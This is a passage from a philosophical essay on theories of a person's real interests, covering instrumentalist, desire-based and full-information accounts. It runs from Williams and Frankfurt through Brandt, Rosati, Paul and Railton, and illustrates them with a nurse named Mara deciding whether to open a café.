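Williams allows that Owen's family might sensibly call him selfish or imprudent, or tell him that everyone would be happier if he felt differently. But once they have given up the claim that his own motives support enlisting, they cannot accuse him of being irrational, an accusation Williams calls "bluff".

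This protects Owen well, and it would protect Mara from a hospital manager who told her that nurses have a reason to stay on the ward whatever they want. But Williams was writing about reasons, not about what is good for people, and the two can differ. He expects most people's motives to include unselfish ones. If Mara wanted above all to pay for her sister's operation, she would have a strong internal reason to hand over her savings, but it would be strange to conclude that she was better off without them. Parfit (1984) makes the same point in *Reasons and Persons* against writers who define what is best for someone as whatever she would most want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Even then, she may most want to do her duty at her own expense. An instrumentalist about interests must therefore count only some of a person's motives, presumably the ones that concern how her own life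 goes. Those motives are hard to pick out for a parent, or for anyone else whose life is bound up with another person's.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Williams's set contains everything that moves a person, including cravings she wants to be rid of. When her motives conflict, an instrumentalist needs to know whether some of them represent her better than others. In his 1971 paper on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt argued that this depends on which of her desires she wants to act on. He called wanting to act on a desire a second-order volition, and distinguished it from merely wanting to have the desire. A man who is curious about addiction may want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting the craving to make him take any.

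*Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes two other addicts whom Frankfurt compares with the unwilling one. The wanton has the same craving but does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is equally dependent but content to be, and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. If second-order volitions show what a person really wants, the unwilling addict really wants to abstain and the willing addict really wants the drug. Frankfurt was trying to explain free will, and did not claim that the drug was good for anyone. Still, an instrumentalist who used second-order volitions to identify real interests would have to count the drug among the willing addict's.

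Gary Watson (1975) disagrees with Frankfurt in *Free Agency*, pointing out that a second-order volition is one more desire. Adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders", and a person might care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton cares about which of his cravings does. Suppose Mara wants not to want cigarettes, but also wishes she worried less about her health. Moving to second-order desires gives her a new conflict without a way to settle it.

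Frankfurt anticipated this problem and replied that a person can stop moving to higher levels of desire without being arbitrary, by identifying decisively with one of her desires, so that no question about higher levels remains. Watson finds this reply either lame or an admission that the levels are not essential to the account. If decisive commitment is enough, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Watson thinks people usually do decide this way, asking what is most worth doing and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they would like to move them to act.

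### Watson on valuing

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. He takes this distinction from Plato, who held that the reasoning part of a person has its own desires for what it judges to be good. Hume, by contrast, thought reason only works out how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere.

A person can want to do something without valuing it at all. Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good at all in what they want to do. More often, people do value what they want, but less than they want it.

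Watson also compares a man who gives up sex because he judges a celibate life more fulfilling with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work. Only the first believes he is giving up something worthwhile. The second may grant that his unsatisfied desire makes him miserable and so gives him some reason to satisfy it. But Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which a cold shower would do just as well as sex.

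Watson does not advise people to distrust their appetites. We value eating partly because we get hungry, and he thinks most of us would feel we had lost something if tasteless capsules took away our hunger and kept us healthy. He also doesn't think a strict conscience always reflects a person's values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Her aversion comes from her upbringing, not her judgment, so it is as foreign to her values as a craving could be.

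Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have anything so clearly articulated. He says a person can disown any one of her values, but only by appealing to other values she holds, and if she disowned them all she would have no point of view left from which to judge anything.

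Watson's account improves on Frankfurt's because it explains why some motives have more authority than others when a person decides what to do. Those motives express her view of what is worth doing. Robert Noggle proposes something similar for well-being. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), he distinguishes the central concerns that make someone the person she is from more peripheral ones, and bases his account of her good on that distinction. Neither proposal guarantees that the motives that count as most a person's own are good for her. Watson can deal with the woman who no longer believes what she was taught about divorce. But a woman who still believes it, and will calmly defend it while her marriage makes her wretched, is valuing and not merely desiring. Critics who think that people adapt their preferences to bad circumstances are mostly worried about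 people like her.

### Mara's cigarettes

Williams's rule about false beliefs does not apply to Mara's craving, which does not rest on one. She wants a cigarette and it would satisfy her, so she has a reason to light one. She also has reasons not to, if she wants to protect her lungs and save money. Frankfurt would identify her with the reasons not to smoke, because she wishes the craving did not move her. Watson would ask what she thinks of smoking when she is not craving a cigarette. She may see nothing good in it, in which case nicotine patches would give her all she has reason to want. Or she may think, as many smokers do, that a cigarette after dinner is one of life's pleasures, though not enough of one to justify smoking. In that case, quitting would be a real loss to her, even if she is right to quit.

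People often go further and say that a smoker like Mara does not really want the cigarette. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who defends a Kantian view, describes a woman about to make herself a martini with white vinegar, which she has mistaken for vodka. We would be right to tell her that she does not really want to drink that. But an addict has made no such mistake about heroin. Korsgaard calls it "not only false but hilarious" to suppose that people's real desires are all so sensible.

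She suspects that those who say this about the addict think it irrational for him to want the drug, and are hiding that opinion in the word "really". When people work out what to do, they are deciding what they ought to want, not discovering what they have wanted all along. This is a good correction to Socrates and Bosanquet as well as to some economists. Mara's real interest may well be to stop smoking, but she really does want the cigarette.

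### Whether reason can concern only means

Korsgaard uses the addict against instrumentalism too. Instrumentalism holds that practical reason consists of a single principle, which tells people to take the means to their ends. If this is a genuine principle and not just a description of how people behave, it must be possible to break it. But instrumentalists tend to explain away every apparent breach by saying that the person was mistaken about the means or did not want the end after all. Korsgaard objects that, on this view, telling someone she ought to see a dentist amounts to predicting that she would go if she understood the state of her tooth. It is like saying that someone who left work an hour ago ought to be home by now. We might predict just as reliably that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but that would not make it a requirement of reason.

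A person can breach the requirement to take the means to her ends only if the ends she has adopted are distinct from whatever she is pursuing at the moment. Mara, for example, adopts the end of giving up smoking, and then fails when she buys a packet on the way home. Korsgaard thinks that only a principle about ends could explain why the end Mara adopted should have authority over the one she is now pursuing. As Wallace (2001) summarises her view, to choose an end is to accept a law about what gives one a reason to act, and that commits a person to the moral law as well as to taking the necessary means. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless some ends are themselves required. If she is right, instrumentalism depends on there being required ends, which it denies.

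Finlay gives the boldest reply in *Against All Reason?*, where he denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Such a requirement would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to meet but that they could also violate, and he argues that no version is both. If Mara's ends are the things she is determined to bring about, we can expect her to take the means, but if she doesn't, we will doubt that she was determined. If her ends are all the things she would like to have, she can fail to take the means, but nobody expects her to pursue everything she would like.

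If Finlay is right, Korsgaard cannot use a rule about means as a step in arguing for other requirements of reason. An instrumentalist about interests doesn't need the rule, because signing the lease would damage some of the things Mara cares about whether or not reason requires her to look after them.

Another of Korsgaard's arguments is a more serious problem for a theory of interests. Satisfying a person's motives as fully as possible means leaving some unsatisfied for the sake of the rest. Even a very strong desire may have to go unsatisfied, so strength alone does not determine which ones to sacrifice. The instrumentalist needs a rule for ranking desires, such as choosing the largest total satisfaction, but a person can have many desires without desiring the largest total. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that the general happiness is good because each person desires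 her own happiness. In both cases, something that perhaps nobody wanted gets its authority from things that people did want.

The best reply is probably to let Mara do the ranking. If she values independence more than security, that settles which should give way, without any outside rule. But the instrumentalist has then borrowed from Watson, and through him from Plato, the idea that valuing something involves judging it to be good. Hume thought reason could fault a passion only for resting on a factual mistake. If a person's ranking involves judging what is good, we can ask whether it could be wrong even when she has all her facts right.

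### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit says this pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

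Parfit does not think that every odd desire is irrational. It is not irrational to love or hate cold showers, or to be unable to bear the sound of squeaking chalk, as many people are, while not minding very similar noises. He objects to treating equally bad pains differently because of an arbitrary line. Another of his examples is a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit points out that this attitude is a cruder form of a very common one, caring less about pain the further off it is.

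Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defends the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. She holds that a person's reasons depend on that person's "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points" (quoted in Walden). On this view, if someone can coherently remain indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, he has no reason to avoid it then.

Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's defence before criticising it. Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He may change his preferences at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. He is then in conflict with himself, since on other days he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. Or he may be indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that evolution has given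 him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, rather as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. Street argues that once we picture Indy in detail, he no longer seems irrational, because he does not really suffer.

Chappell replies that Indy's case then tests nothing, because his Tuesday pains are different from other people's. To make the pains comparable, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both caused by a machine. On Tuesday the machine would also switch off Indy's detachment, perhaps by making him believe that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

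An instrumentalist about interests could reply, though Chappell does not consider it, that a person's interests depend on the motives he has throughout his life, not only on those he has when he chooses. While Indy is on the machine, he believes that it is Wednesday and desperately wants the pain to stop. Parfit's man also wants his agony to stop once Tuesday arrives. On this view, choosing Tuesday is bad for both men, judged by their own motives. The only man with no motive against Tuesday pain is the detached Indy, and it is doubtful that anything bad happens to him.

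This answer raises two problems. For Williams, a person's reasons depend on the motives they have now, so Parfit's man may have no reason on Sunday to do what is in his interest on Tuesday. Adding up motives across a lifetime also brings back the problem of Parfit's addictive drug, which would create a strong desire every morning and satisfy it. The instrumentalist needs to count the desire to escape agony without counting the desire for the next dose. Watson's distinction may help, since few people would value a life of daily injections, but someone could come to value that too.

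Street says the same about an imagined Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer and whose wants are coherent. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), she replies that we should set aside our intuitions about moral reasons, which may differ from the reasons a person has overall. That may help with Caligula, whose victims are other people, but it doesn't address the case of agony on Tuesdays, where the objection wasn't a moral one.

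Williams gives the less fanciful example of a man who needs medicine and "consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health". Suppose that he has no false beliefs, and that no deliberation from his own motives would make him care. Williams accepts that the man then has no internal reason to take the medicine. An instrumentalist about interests must add that, if he never comes to care, recovering is not in his interest either, whereas an objectivist who counts health as a good can say that it is. Williams remarks that we can seldom know that anyone is like this. When we insist that the man has a reason to take his medicine, we usually assume that at some level he must want to be well. We are probably right most of the time, but this is a guess about what he wants, and he denies it.

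## Real interests as what a fully informed person would want

On a full-information account, what is good for Mara depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant about both lives, on the ward and at the café, and had it all vividly in mind. Her current wants change with what she pictures. She wants to stay on the ward when she pictures the café on a wet Sunday evening, but she wants to ring the estate agent when she pictures it on a sunny Saturday with every table taken. Both pictures are accurate but incomplete, so neither is enough to determine what is good for her.

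Philosophers have proposed many versions of this account, and nearly all of them fit one schema:

x is good for S if and only if S would want x under conditions C.

C has to include information, because if it were simply the state S is in now, whatever she wanted would be good for her.

*On the limits of idealized values* states the schema with "if and only if, and because". The "because" matters, since an objectivist could agree that a fully informed Mara would want whatever is good for her, on the grounds that knowledge had made her a better judge. Defenders of full-information accounts make the stronger claim that a life is good for her because she would want it.

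Information also plays a larger role here than it did for the instrumentalist. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Williams would look for a way Sobel could deliberate from what he already cares about to wanting pineapple. A full-information account doesn't require this, because it is enough that tasting pineapple would cause him to want it.

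### Mill, Sidgwick and Rawls

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind, not just greater in amount. His test was to ask people who had experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If nearly all of them prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A contented fool's opinion doesn't count, because he knows only his own side of the question. Some people who have known the finer pleasures still give them up for coarser ones. Mill replied that these people have lost the capacity to enjoy the finer ones, which he thought was easily lost. He may have been right about some of them, but he could use the same reply to disqualify any judge who disagreed with him.

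Mill's test relies on other people's judgment. To apply it, Mara would have to poll former nurses who now run cafés, and most of them might be nothing like her. Later writers still required experience of both options but let each person judge for herself. As Sobel puts the idea, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for itself, moral considerations aside, then that one is better for her. But nobody can spend the same ten years both nursing and running a café.

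Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), relied on imagination instead. He considered the proposal that a person's good on the whole is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and adequately realised them in imagination. Imagining these consequences would produce desires and aversions, which would combine into one overall desire, and the object of that desire would be her good. Sidgwick doubted that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk about someone's good, and he preferred to say that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. Many of his successors adopted the first formula and did not share his doubts about it.

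John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. He first eliminated plans that fail certain principles of rational choice. Under these principles, a person should prefer a plan that achieves her ends more effectively, achieves all the ends of another plan and some further ones, or is more likely to succeed. Several plans usually survive, and she chooses among them using what Rawls called deliberative rationality. She considers, in light of all the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like, and picks the one that would best fulfil her more fundamental desires. Her real good is whatever that plan aims at. Someone who does her best with the information she has may still choose a different plan, and Rawls did not blame her for the gap between her apparent good and her real one.

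Rawls also accepted an odd consequence of this view. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. We would first suspect that the man is neurotic, or that he would come to prefer other pleasures if he knew them. But Rawls concluded that if the man's nature really is like that, then counting grass is his good.

### Harsanyi's informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi wanted a measure of welfare that respected people's own wants without counting their mistakes. In a 1977 essay, he contrasted a person's manifest preferences, which show in her choices, with her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he called the two kinds actual and informed preferences. In his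 example there, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would work. Ron's informed preference is for A.

Harsanyi also explained that information changes a preference by correcting the assumptions behind it. Someone choosing between two concerts, for example, makes assumptions about how good the music at each will be, what it will teach him and whether he will meet his friends there. Information does not determine how much he cares about music compared with company, which depends on drives he was born with or has acquired. People with the same facts may therefore have different informed preferences.

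Few everyday preferences would pass Harsanyi's test. A habitual coffee drinker knows from experience that coffee satisfies him, but he has tried few alternatives, so he cannot conclude that he would still choose coffee if he were fully informed. Harsanyi thought this hardly mattered, since even the best possible drink would improve the man's life very little, but the same lack of information matters more when someone chooses a career.

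Harsanyi also did not assume that informed people would all make the sensible choice. A drug addict's informed preference is whatever he decides would be better for him after carefully considering the facts, whether that is quitting or continuing. If he decides on quitting, that remains his informed preference even if he keeps failing. Most dying patients would choose to keep taking their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones because he preferred to be able to think clearly.

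Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Most people would agree with him about the hand-washer. But the hand-washer may already know everything there is to know about germs, so more information wouldn't remove his preference. Harsanyi says that the washing goes against the man's true preferences at a deeper level, which brings back Frankfurt and Watson's question of which wants are most a person's own.

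Some preferences don't rest on any belief that facts could correct. Harsanyi describes people who dislike a stranger because his looks or accent remind them of a bad teacher, perhaps without noticing why. Telling them that the stranger was never their teacher will not help much, because they never believed he was.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed treating wants of this kind with what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire by repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading. Brandt kept only the facts and logic from what therapists do. He ruled out the therapist's prestige, talk of good and bad, rewards, punishments and even relaxation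 exercises, because any of them might introduce values.

Suppose that Mara's love of independence began with a bullying ward sister in her first job. Her treatment would go like this:

1. She identifies the desire as it is for its own sake, setting aside what independence might bring her.
2. She collects the relevant facts, among them that few of her later managers were bullies.
3. Whenever she longs to be rid of bosses, she pictures those facts as vividly as she can.
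4. If the longing fades for good, it was irrational. If it survives, it is rational.

The facts gradually remove Mara's longing, much as meeting enough friendly dogs removes a fear of dogs. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that this is not reasoning. She argues in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones when he meant to separate rational from irrational. Brandt might have replied that he was free to define "rational" as he liked. But the question for a theory of interests is whether the desires that survive this process are a good guide to what benefits a person.

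There is reason to doubt that a desire that survives Brandt's treatment reflects a person's real interests. Brandt defined a rational desire as one that is not irrational, so any desire that the treatment cannot shift counts as rational. He acknowledged that this includes desires learned too early and too firmly to be dislodged. Sennett points out that the definition also covers the desires of a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger, and of an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job. Sennett suggests a third category, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Mara's craving for cigarettes might belong there. She has nursed people with lung disease, so she has already had much of the treatment, and she still wants to smoke. The craving's persistence shows how strongly she acquired it, but is little evidence of whether smoking is good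 for her.

### Pictures of the same fact

Both Sidgwick and Brandt required vividness because people often know a fact without being affected by it. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, and that each may move her differently. Suppose that running the café would take seventy hours a week. Mara can think of this as a number, picture herself locking up at ten at night, or remember how her feet ached after a double shift. The picture might leave her wanting the café while the memory puts her off it, though neither contains anything false. If both are vivid, asking for the more vivid one does not help to choose between them.

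Mara could try every way of presenting the facts. But the result may then depend on the order and on how long she spends on each, and to pick the mixture that leads to the right choice, we must already know what that choice is. A defender can fairly answer that the problem is smaller in easy cases. Probably no vivid representation of petrol would make anyone want to drink it with tonic. If every reasonable way of presenting the facts leads to the same desire, the account gives a definite answer, and if they lead to different desires, perhaps there is no definite answer to give. But most people who consult a theory of interests about a career have a difficult case.

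In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard (1990) describes cases in which vivid attention would make a person lose a desire that seemed sound. A man enjoys dining with other people, but would be too disgusted to join them if he vividly pictured what was happening inside their bodies. An honest official turns down a bribe, but might take it if he dwelt on everything the money would do for him.

The bribe is the weaker case against a theory of interests, because the official's dishonesty is what troubles us, and we can think him wrong to take the money without thinking it would be bad for him. The dinner is harder to answer. We want to say that the man need not picture digestion because it has nothing to do with the value of eating with friends. But that is already a judgment about what makes such dinners good, and a full-information account was supposed to derive that from his informed wants.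 Brandt could tell the man to keep picturing his friends' insides until the disgust wore off, as it does for medical students. That might well work, but it would be strange if the value of his dinners depended on how quickly he gets used to unpleasant thoughts.

### Knowing a life from the inside

Defenders have added conditions to C over the years. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) combines these additions into one demanding version, in which S must have full information about every life open to her, be able to understand it, have experienced all those lives, and be rational about means and ends. Shemmer arrives at the experience condition, which looks extravagant, by considering a choice between two films. Someone can know all about both films and still not know how they would affect him until he watches them. The same is presumably true of a thirty-year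 career in catering.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach fails when the informed person has to compare lives. To do so, she must appreciate each life as it would be for someone living it, and hold them together in one mind. Sobel considers several ways the informed person might do this.

She might compare reports from honest witnesses who describe each life as fully as language allows. But some experiences reveal things that no description conveys. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour. Plausibly, she still learns something when she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. Mara is better placed than that scientist, since she already knows what it is to be tired, to deal with the public and to be short of money. A café owner could tell her a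 good deal by comparing the work to a night shift. But it would be harder to convey what the café means to someone who has given it ten years, and that might be what matters most to that person about running it.

She might live the lives one after another, keeping her memories as she goes, but then each life affects the next. Mara may find a monthly salary blissful if she comes to the ward after a bankruptcy, but take it for granted if she starts there. Three lives can come in six orders and ten lives in 3,628,800, and we have no reason to treat one order as correct. Some lives also can't come later in any series. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other lives her society offers. Someone who had already lived a dozen of them could do the farm work, but she could not experience a life that includes that ignorance. The same goes for the sheltered monk who has no conception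 of being a cook.

People who test ice cream have a similar problem. Sobel's later paper says they can have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours and can vary the order. For whole lives, amnesia would take the place of cleansing the palate. The informed person lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on, until all her memories return together at the end. This lets her experience even the Amish life, because she remembers no other life while living it.

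The difficulty comes when Mara's memories of both lives return. She remembers thinking, during ten years in the café, that nothing mattered more than running her own place, and thinking, during ten years on the ward, that the café would have been a selfish waste of her training. Both verdicts were sincere, and she reached each one while living the life in question. To choose between them, she needs a view of her own about independence and service. If she takes that view from one of the two lives, she will favor that life. If she takes it from neither, we need to know where it came from and why it should decide the matter. Remembering that something once mattered to her enormously is also different from caring about it now, just as a man can recall every detail of being in love with someone and feel only embarrassment.

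Sobel may be asking for more precision than the account needs. We call some heads bald and others not, though we could argue about many in between. In the same way, it might be definitely true that the café would be better for Mara than a prison sentence, and neither true nor false that it would be better than the ward. This seems right, and it answers the objection that the account never settles any comparison. But the comparisons it settles are mostly ones Mara could have made unaided.

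### An advisor with no character

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, takes the problem further, from what the informed person would have to know to what she would have to be like. Rosati's name for such a person is an Ideal Advisor. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, brings out the argument by comparing lives with ice cream. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach can try both and remain the same person, with the same tastes. Choosing between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and a life spent stubbornly ignoring them is different, because it means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

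1. To appreciate a life fully, a person needs the sensibilities of someone suited to it.
2. Some lives call for sensibilities that one character cannot combine, such as deep sympathy and contented indifference.
3. An advisor who fully appreciates all these lives must therefore be able to take on any sensibility and drop it again.
4. Someone as changeable as that has no settled character of her own.
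5. Without a settled character, she has nothing from which to prefer one life to another.

Loughran gives a starker example of the second step in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*. He doubts that anyone who knows what deep compassion feels like could also be fully and vividly aware of what it is like to delight in other people's suffering.

In ordinary life, people seem more flexible than this. Novelists write convincing sadists without becoming cruel, and someone who has lost her faith may remember well what it was like to pray. Such people appreciate a way of life they do not share, and they still have characters and preferences. Rosati's defenders will answer that this appreciation is only partial, because the novelist understands the sadist's delight without feeling it. This answer works only because the account requires full appreciation, which a novelist does not need.

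We could try to repair the account by giving the advisor a character. Loughran points out that people who grew up differently react differently to the same events, and would still do so even if they could take in every possible experience almost at once. What an informed person wants will therefore depend on her earlier upbringing. He counts this against the account, because full information was meant to remove such differences. A subjectivist may not mind, since Mara's interests ought to depend on what Mara is like.

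But the repair creates a problem even for a subjectivist. If the advisor keeps Mara's present character throughout, she judges the café as a nurse would, and she may miss what people come to love about the work. If her character changes as she learns, then what she ends up wanting depends on which life changed her last. Taking away her character would remove the bias but leave her with no preferences. So it is unclear that the advisor would want anything. Even if she did, Rosati argues, Mara might have no reason to care what it was.

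### Making do with less information

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an Ideal Advisor leads to trouble, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts on which a person must know everything about her options. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

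Mara can act on this version. She can study a café's accounts, talk to owners who are thriving and to some who went bankrupt, and spend her annual leave working in someone else's café. She can do all this without becoming a different person. If she still wants the café afterwards, her desire has survived a fairly severe test.

The weakness of the limited version is that it makes Mara's interests depend on what she can find out. In Heathwood's cherry pie example, if no doctor could detect the allergy, the person who eats the pie would have wanted it even when she knew everything she was capable of knowing, so the limited version implies that eating it was good for her. The obvious remedy is to treat facts and acquaintance separately. We could ask what Mara would want if she knew every fact about the café that words can convey, including those nobody could have told her, but had only as much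 first-hand acquaintance as her own character can take in. This solves the problem with the pie, but it does not say how much acquaintance is enough. A month behind the counter might charm Mara, while six months would wear her out.

Shemmer thinks Sobel's and Rosati's argument succeeds against the account as usually stated, but he puts it aside to press another. He considers a version in which the informed self advises the actual one, and he argues that such advice has to be reasonable. The actual self, or at least someone she has good reason to trust, must in principle be able to see what justifies it. If a man is about to drink petrol, his informed self can easily meet this condition, since anyone can test what is in the glass and the man already wants to stay alive. But if the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it, Shemmer holds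 that the informed self has no justification to offer. Tasting vanilla caused the preference, but it does not connect vanilla with anything the actual man already wants.

On this view, only information that is publicly available and bears on a person's existing aims can show that something is good for her. This gives definite answers, but Shemmer thinks some of them are wrong. He describes going to the latest Bond because he is in the mood for an action film. It is a good action film, but he hates every minute because watching it makes him want something subtler. He would have loved a drama. Most of us would say the drama would have been better for him, but nothing he could have learned beforehand would have given him a reason to want it. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the account or our intuition about the film.

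He may have made the choice harder than it is. If the man learns that vanilla delighted someone with exactly his palate, he has good evidence that it would delight him too, and presumably he already wants to enjoy his pudding. Shemmer considers a reply of this kind and calls it circular, because a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is and so cannot start from a desire for pleasure. But most people do want to enjoy themselves, whatever the correct theory of pleasure is, and the instrumentalist can count that desire among their others. Mara's wish to enjoy her work could likewise count in favor of the café. This reply is weaker when the experience would change what she enjoys.

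### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, discusses choices of that sort. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, as eating durian does for someone who has never tasted one. An experience is personally transformative if it also changes who she is or what she cares about most. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example. The paper *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs the key part of her argument from two premises, in effect these:

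1. Nobody knows what an experience is like until she has had it.
2. Nobody can judge, even roughly, how good or bad an experience would be for her in itself unless she knows what it is like.

People facing such a choice therefore can't even roughly judge the value of what they are choosing. So they can't decide in the way that seems most natural, by imagining each future and picking the one they would like better.

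Both premises use the phrase "what it is like", but they may require different degrees of knowledge. It is plausible that nobody knows exactly what running a café is like until she has run one. But a rough judgment may require only rough knowledge, which Mara can get from similar experiences in her own life and from other people. Paul herself accepts that we can know, without trying it, that being eaten by a shark would be dreadful. So her argument is strongest where a new experience could be either wonderful or awful and a person can't tell which from her past, which is truer of having a child than of opening a café.

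Paul's conclusion is about what a person can know when she decides, so strictly speaking it is compatible with full-information accounts. Mara cannot discover what she would want if fully informed, but there may still be a fact about what she would want. Similarly, the German panel data on the newly self-employed give Mara a reason to lower her hopes a little, but she can't tell from them whether she will be an exception.

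Personal transformation is a more direct threat, because it changes the wants that were supposed to provide the answer. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone considering marriage who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. The opposite pattern, in which people come to prefer the option they chose, is probably more common. After ten years in the café, Mara might be unable to imagine going back to the ward, and after ten more years on the ward she might hate the thought of the café. She isn't missing a fact in either case. She can know all about both sets of preferences and still need another preference to choose between them.

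Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Mara can answer that now from the wants she already has. If she is curious about who she would be after ten years of running the café, that curiosity is a reason to try it. But she might be just as curious about a life that would make her miserable.

Meeting the café owner she might become wouldn't help Mara much either. That woman might love the life and want nothing else for herself, because she has gained the skills, regular customers and resilience that make it bearable. She might still think it a poor idea for a tired nurse who has none of these. On Railton's version of the account, Mara's real interests therefore depend on what her fully informed self would want for her as she is now.

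## What the informed self would want for the actual self

A fully informed Mara would not bother to open the landlord's letter, because she would already know the rent. The actual Mara badly needs to open it. This is awkward for the simple schema of full-information accounts:

1. Learning the rent is good for Mara if and only if she would want to learn it if she were fully informed.
2. If she were fully informed, she would already know the rent and would not want to learn it.
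3. So learning the rent is not good for her.

The conclusion is absurd, and the error is in the first step. Full information was meant to reveal what was good for Mara, but it also removes the ignorance that made the letter useful to her. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, credits Robert Shope with identifying it in many areas of philosophy in 1978. It can occur whenever someone explains what is true of a thing now by what would be true of it in other conditions, because those conditions may change the feature being explained. Defining a dark room as one that would look dark with the light on makes the same mistake, because turning on the light removes the darkness.

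A defender of the schema could answer that the letter is only a means. A fully informed Mara would still want to keep her savings, and reading the letter would help the actual Mara keep hers. But some things seem worth having for their own sake only if you haven't had them. Robertson discusses Sobel's example of a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once and never want again. Someone who has never tasted it seems to have a reason to try it, but his fully informed self has already tasted it and doesn't want any more.

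### A and A+

Railton avoids the fallacy by asking the informed person a different question. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual individual, A, whose wants may rest on ignorance or confusion. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give A unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. He is now A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's place. What A+ wants for himself does not matter.
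3. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to his answer. Railton calls them the "reduction basis", and says that they give A an objective interest.
4. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of his objective interests.

Mara-Plus doesn't need the letter herself, but she knows that in Mara's place she would not know the rent, so she would want Mara to read it. Similarly, someone who has tried the food with the unique taste would recommend it to a version of himself who has not.

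Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows all this, and also knows that clear liquids would soon help and exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want to want clear liquids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

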